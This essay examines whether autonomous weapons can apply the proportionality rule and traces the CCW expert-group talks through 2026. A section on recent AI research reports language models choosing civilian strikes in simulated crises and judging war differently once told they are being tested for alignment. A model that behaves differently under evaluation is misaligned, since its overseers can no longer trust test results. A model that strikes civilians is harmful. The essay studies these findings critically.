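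Rieke Arendt, a doctoral candidate at Potsdam, answered both Wuschka and Crootof in May, in a post with the same title as Crootof's, *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015). She distinguished automated weapons, in which a given input always produces the same output, from autonomous ones, which have some freedom to choose. The Harpy is only automated, because it fires whenever it detects a matching radar, so the human commander has to take all the precautions. Arendt and Crootof gave the same answer for weapons that already existed.

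They disagreed about weapons that really choose their targets. Article 57 places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Arendt concluded that the weapon itself would then have to make the final assessment. She thought such a weapon could estimate both civilian harm and military advantage, since simulation software already predicted the effects of attacks and programmers could assign high values to military bases and to vulnerable places such as schools. But nobody had found a way to quantify the final weighing of the two. Until someone did, the weapon could lawfully carry out only attacks unlikely to cause any civilian harm.

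Arendt's reading of Article 57 is hard to accept. A commander who releases a weapon to search for targets has also decided on an attack, and giving the machine a legal duty that it cannot answer for would not relieve the commander of his own. But her practical limit doesn't depend on that reading. It extends van den Boogaard's high-seas example to any place where the weapon can reliably establish that no civilians are at risk. Under it, the four people in the house in the tank example would be enough to stop the attack.

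### Limits that people set in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher would allow more than Arendt. They suggest that a human could set the maximum civilian harm acceptable for each kind of target, and the weapon would not fire if the expected harm exceeded that limit. The limit would have to be very low or adjustable, because the value of a target changes. Destroying a command post early in a war may be worth far more than destroying it when the enemy is close to defeat. Schmitt and Thurnher think that a limit of one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If the situation didn't justify even one death, the commander would not send a weapon whose limit he couldn't change. With a limit of one, the aircraft in the example would not fire, because its estimate is two deaths.

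They also foresee weapons that would adjust the limit themselves. Such a weapon might accept more civilian harm when it finds a concentration of tanks, or when a tank is heading for the front. Humans would still have approved the method of adjustment, but the more variables it used, the less exactly they would know what they had approved.

A limit for each target also does not cap the total harm. Under a limit of one civilian death per tank, a weapon could destroy twelve tanks and kill twelve civilians without exceeding the limit, and the last tank might have much less military value than the first. A staff that applied van den Boogaard's approach to the whole operation would need a limit on the combined harm and a way to update the value of the remaining targets. Neither is technically hard to imagine, but humans would have to choose both.

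Still, Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that machines would soon assess military advantage robustly on their own. They were more cautious on this point than van den Boogaard was three years later, although they were the ones arguing against a ban. They expected humans to keep making the actual decision by programming the weapon, choosing where to launch it or changing its instructions remotely.

Their case against a ban relies on an attacker's duty to choose the means of attack that would least harm civilians without sacrificing military advantage. An autonomous weapon might have better sensors than the available crewed systems, carry non-lethal weapons that they lack, or make better decisions in a fast-changing environment. If states banned it, an attacker could lawfully use the more harmful alternative. Under the same duty, an attacker could not use the autonomous weapon if a human-controlled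 one would do less harm without sacrificing military advantage or putting its operator at significant risk.

Schmitt and Thurnher point out that humans also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The case supports giving software a role in establishing facts, but it has little bearing on who should decide how many civilian deaths a target is worth.

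The argument shows that a total ban might deprive civilians of better protection if autonomous weapons turn out to provide it, but it doesn't establish that they will. Armed forces could also fit some of the same sensors and non-lethal weapons to systems under human control. The argument is also compatible with a narrower ban on letting machines make the final judgement.

Craig Martin sees a problem in the law as well as the technology. He expects autonomous weapons to be developed and deployed without a prohibition, and argues that they would probably have difficulty applying proportionality reliably and predictably in certain operational contexts. He therefore wants states to adjust IHL so that its core principles continue to constrain these weapons. A new rule might, for example, limit long unsupervised missions, which Crootof advises against. At present commanders have to infer such a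 limit from general duties, and some may infer a looser one than others. An express rule would reduce that freedom, if states could agree on it.

### What AI systems have shown since

In 2015 Wuschka could assume that a machine would need either instructions for every situation or a table of fixed values. Large language models need neither, and can give an answer about a situation nobody programmed them to handle. That weakens this part of his argument and makes the quality of the answers more important.

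Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested three such models as decision-makers in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The average simulated civilian casualty value of the models' strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Developers have since released newer models, and Drinkall did not test versions adapted for military use or measure the models against correct proportionality judgements. But choosing a model can also mean choosing how much civilian harm to tolerate, and a commander would need to know how much that is.

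Newer language models answer differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 of them how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied five factors, including civilian victims and the probability of success, and collected 12,800 answers. When he told the models in one added sentence that he was testing their alignment with human values, their average willingness fell from 20.72 to 7.29. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 with it.

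The experiment concerned the decision to go to war and described civilian losses to the models only as "high" or "low", so it doesn't measure how they would judge a single strike. It is relevant to testing, because if a model weighs civilian harm differently when it has been told about the test, good results in a trial are weak evidence of how it would behave in combat. This problem would have to be addressed before test results could settle van den Boogaard's doubt about trust.

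Other recent work keeps a human in charge and uses software as an adviser, as van den Boogaard suggested. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system that records who authorised an engagement and blocks any outside the mission plan. Software may inform the proportionality judgement, but the commander and the legal officer make it. Blocking an attack outside the plan is much simpler than deciding whether an attack within it is proportionate.

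Humans and AI systems can also go wrong when they assess proportionality together. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human and an AI system planning to suppress an air-defence network without physical force, at the risk of cutting civilian fibre connections. The simulated team first reaches a lawful balance, but under high uncertainty the expected military advantage falls sharply while the civilian harm stays high. The results depend on the values and equations chosen for the model, so they illustrate a possible failure but don't estimate how often real teams would fail.

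Evidence from actual operations is less encouraging than Schmitt and Thurnher's argument. Namir Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars, examines the early use in Somalia of Project Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme. It reports that civilian harm increased when the programme was introduced and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase, since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them also affect civilian harm. But supporters cannot cite this early experience as proof that such systems protect civilians.

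Speed is also a problem when software advises and a commander decides. McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, warn that AI systems can generate potential targets faster than people can properly check them. A commander with a few seconds for each target could personally approve every strike and still have no time to find out why the tank matters, who is in the house, or whether the infantry could get there first.

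## What rules for autonomous weapons does van den Boogaard favour, and what have states agreed?

In March 2024 van den Boogaard argued that people must keep judgement and control over any autonomous weapon that the law allows. He worked within the two-tier approach, a proposal to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. States have agreed on much less. In September 2026 they accepted a non-binding text that calls for control and human judgement. In November they gave themselves two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding.

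He made this argument in a personal capacity on *Opinio Juris*, as the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons opened a new round of talks. The GGE has met in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

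### Ten years without a definition

After ten years of talks, states still had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Van den Boogaard writes that over the previous year, some states that saw themselves as opponents could have found common ground on what to prohibit and regulate if they had shared an understanding of the systems under discussion. If one delegation is thinking of a ship's missile defences and another of a drone that hunts people in a city, they will argue about a ban on "autonomous weapons" even if they agree about both machines.

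States had also spent years trying to define "meaningful human control", a phrase van den Boogaard calls a "lightning conductor". Because states could not define the weapons, they tried to agree on how much human control their lawful use requires, and they failed at that too. Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), then the Dutch foreign and defence ministers, listed several competing terms, including "sufficient human control" and "appropriate human control".

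He is right that the new phrase was no easier to define, but states had a better reason to discuss it than his metaphor suggests. Two states that agree on the definition of autonomous weapons can still disagree about whether someone must look at the target before each strike.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

France and Germany introduced the two-tier approach to the GGE in 2021, and a larger group of states resubmitted it in 2022. The first tier would prohibit certain types of autonomous weapon, and the second would set rules for all the others. Van den Boogaard was unsure whether the approach would work, because states would have to agree on which types to prohibit, and a prohibition might soon be out of date in such a fast-moving field.

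He also saw that states could reach an agreement under this approach that changed little. They might agree only on a one-sentence ban on autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with IHL, but IHL already forbids using those weapons. Some CCW protocols are very short, so such a ban would not look out of place, but states would still have to decide how to regulate all other autonomous weapons.

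Such a ban would add little to the proportionality rule. A weapon that attacks every vehicle in a town, regardless of who is nearby, is unlawful with or without the ban. The ban also wouldn't help a commander determine whether a more discriminating weapon may search the same town for an hour. A second-tier rule could settle that question, for instance by limiting the length of the search or requiring someone to watch the area.

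### Decisions that people must keep

For van den Boogaard, the main problem is that some decisions, in some contexts, "are not to be delegated to algorithms". One reason he gives is that the law may require human judgement, for example to apply the proportionality rule and take precautions in a complex, changing environment where civilians are present. The other is that it may be impossible to guarantee sufficient control, because a self-learning algorithm could act unpredictably.

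Here van den Boogaard distinguishes between surroundings instead of the levels of command he used in 2015, so even a single tactical strike in a busy street may call for human judgement.

The legal reason needs another premise, because the text of the proportionality rule does not mention algorithms. Hoekstra and Ollongren supply the premise that IHL places the duties of distinction, precautions and proportionality on the individual who plans, authorises or carries out an attack. This is a good argument for making a person accountable for the assessment, but it does not settle when that person must make it. Crootof's answer was that a commander can do so before launch.

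By contrast, van den Boogaard accepts early judgement for anti-missile systems in unpopulated areas, where people have dealt with judgement and control "long before the actual launch".

This is convincing for a ship on the open ocean. Engineers can establish years in advance that the system distinguishes a missile from an airliner. The captain then decides whether the surrounding sea and sky are empty enough to switch it on. Neither conclusion is likely to change in the seconds before a missile arrives. Two Dutch advisory bodies, whose 2021 report Hoekstra and Ollongren summarise, point out that people react too slowly to stop hypersonic missiles. If someone had to approve each interception, the ship would in practice have no defence against them.

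How early someone made a decision matters less than how quickly the facts behind it can change. If the ship sails into a busy strait, the captain's assessment no longer holds, even though the engineers' findings do. Even water with nobody on it can lie under an air route, and the *Vincennes* disaster happened over the sea.

Most uses of autonomous weapons on land would fall between the two cases. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy armoured vehicles on a desert road where a farm truck passes about once an hour. If the weapon searches for ten minutes, the commander can check the road beforehand and will usually be right to expect no trucks. If it searches for six hours, the commander has to expect about six. Van den Boogaard doesn't say how long a search can last before somebody has to watch the road.

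### How Dutch policy changed

The Dutch government did not always want new rules. In an April statement to the GGE, the Netherlands (2019) said the existing legal framework was sufficient. Its diplomat Reint Vogelaar argued that humans can already assess distinction, proportionality and precautions during the targeting process, and that there was no reason to assume autonomous weapons were unlawful by definition as long as they remained under meaningful human control.

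Vogelaar put more weight on weapons reviews, the checks that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires before a state adopts a new weapon. In the Netherlands, legal, operational, technical, medical and political specialists carry out the review, and the minister must approve the result. When the Ministry of Defence tells parliament that it is buying weapons with autonomous functions, it reports what the review found about meaningful human control.

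A review of this kind can establish that a weapon is accurate enough for some lawful uses, but not whether a particular future attack will cause excessive civilian harm, because the reviewers know neither the target nor who will be near it. The 2019 position therefore depended heavily on the people in the targeting process having enough time and information.

In 2021 the two advisory bodies recommended banning fully autonomous weapons and allowing partially autonomous ones under meaningful human control. They thought regulation should mainly specify existing law in more detail. Hoekstra and Ollongren accepted the proposed ban in full in June 2022. They wrote that the Netherlands had long been among the states that wanted to clarify the law but were not yet willing to support a ban. The 2019 statement reads more like the position of states that consider existing law adequate.

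Hoekstra and Ollongren faced the same problem with banning autonomous weapons that van den Boogaard described two years later. The ministers wanted to separate the weapons that armed forces can develop and use under existing law from those they cannot, which risks prohibiting only what is already illegal. They warned that too narrow a definition could leave the ban without practical effect. Too broad a definition would cover systems the Netherlands relies on, such as the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, and the Patriot air defence system.

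Van den Boogaard's personal position on human judgement is close to the official one. Hoekstra and Ollongren argued that a missile approaching over the open sea requires a different degree of control from chaotic fighting in a densely populated area. For that reason, they declined to adopt a definition of meaningful human control. They preferred to base regulation on criteria such as the type of target, how long the weapon operates and how large an area it covers. The same criteria matter in the desert road example. The ministers gave no figures.

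Van den Boogaard goes further than the ministers in saying that certain decisions must not be delegated at all, while they speak mostly of degrees of control. The government bases its policy on a distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons, a distinction he does not use in the post. He joined the Dutch delegation between the two official statements, but the timing alone does not show that he influenced the change.

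### The text of September 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026. States had asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. In den Bosch proposed a draft, known as the rolling text, at the second session of 2024, and delegations revised it over the next two years.

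Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the draft. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegations at the same session were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states in favour of negotiating. They included 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of the total, but the CCW needs all its parties to agree.

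The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch described its contents to a preparatory meeting the following week, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic transcript of his speech. The agreed elements affirm that IHL applies to these weapons. They require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and specify how people exercise both. They also include measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

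In den Bosch did not mention proportionality separately. The rule applies as part of IHL, and the requirement to understand a weapon's effects supports it, because people must be able to predict harm before they can weigh it against military advantage. That requirement also addresses van den Boogaard's concern about unpredictable algorithms. Whether his other concern, about decisions that the law reserves for people, is addressed depends on what states mean by control and human judgement.

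States interpret these references differently. Turkey said, according to another United Nations transcript, that they create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes. On that view, a state could accept the whole text without changing how it uses its weapons.

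The report also contains the definition that van den Boogaard had found missing, though the GGE calls it a characterisation. It covers any combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, and so cause loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari says this wording leaves several questions open. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, had referred to a "functionally integrated combination", which tied each component more closely to the weapon. Sari doubts In den Bosch's view that the new phrase is equivalent. In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and a separate unit may fire, and the roles can change from one attack to the next. Nobody could then say in advance which components make up the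 weapon, or be sure which of them need a legal review.

The reference to loss of life is narrower than the proportionality rule, which also covers injury and damage to property. The gap is probably small, since most weapons that can destroy a building can also kill the people inside. An interceptor that could hit only uncrewed missiles might fall outside the characterisation, which would be consistent with van den Boogaard's view that such systems are mostly unproblematic.

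The Dutch government welcomed the outcome as a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Austria was less satisfied. It told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the text did not reflect all the progress made, but judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

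### Consensus as a veto

The CCW's review conference in November 2026 was to make the next decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Netherlands was not among the seven, but that does not mean it opposed negotiations, since it had just chaired the expert group and van den Boogaard had named it in 2024 among the supporters of a legally binding instrument.

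Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but he gives the successive wordings in detail. A clear majority first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. At around two on Saturday morning, the draft wording was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and an hour and a half later both had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

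Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, also attributes the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition. After the agreement, the conference president still expected the coming work to follow the two-tier approach by making clear which weapons IHL prohibits and which states may regulate, according to Sputnik's *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency. But states had just removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate, so that phrase no longer obliges them to produce either tier.

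In 2022, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained that certain states were "using the consensus principle as a veto to progress". Van den Boogaard quoted this complaint in 2024 but was more hopeful. He admitted that regulation seemed to be at an early stage and that some states were in no hurry, but he thought there was hope of an agreement because many states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, were taking part constructively.

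The September report partly supports his view, because states with very different interests did agree on a text. The events of November support the Campaign's view, because they showed that a state could participate actively and still use a veto. In September, Russia had praised the GGE's work and promised to contribute constructively, but it told the same United Nations meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions.

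The outcome of the November review conference also weakens van den Boogaard's diagnosis. He had claimed only that the lack of a definition prevented agreement in some instances, which may well be true. But states had an agreed characterisation by then and still could not agree to negotiate. Their dispute was over whether to have new binding rules at all, which no definition could have resolved.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look outside the CCW, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Hoekstra and Ollongren considered that route in 2022 and thought it highly doubtful that a treaty could be effective without the major military powers. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could contain the detailed limits on time, area and target that the CCW text lacks, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.
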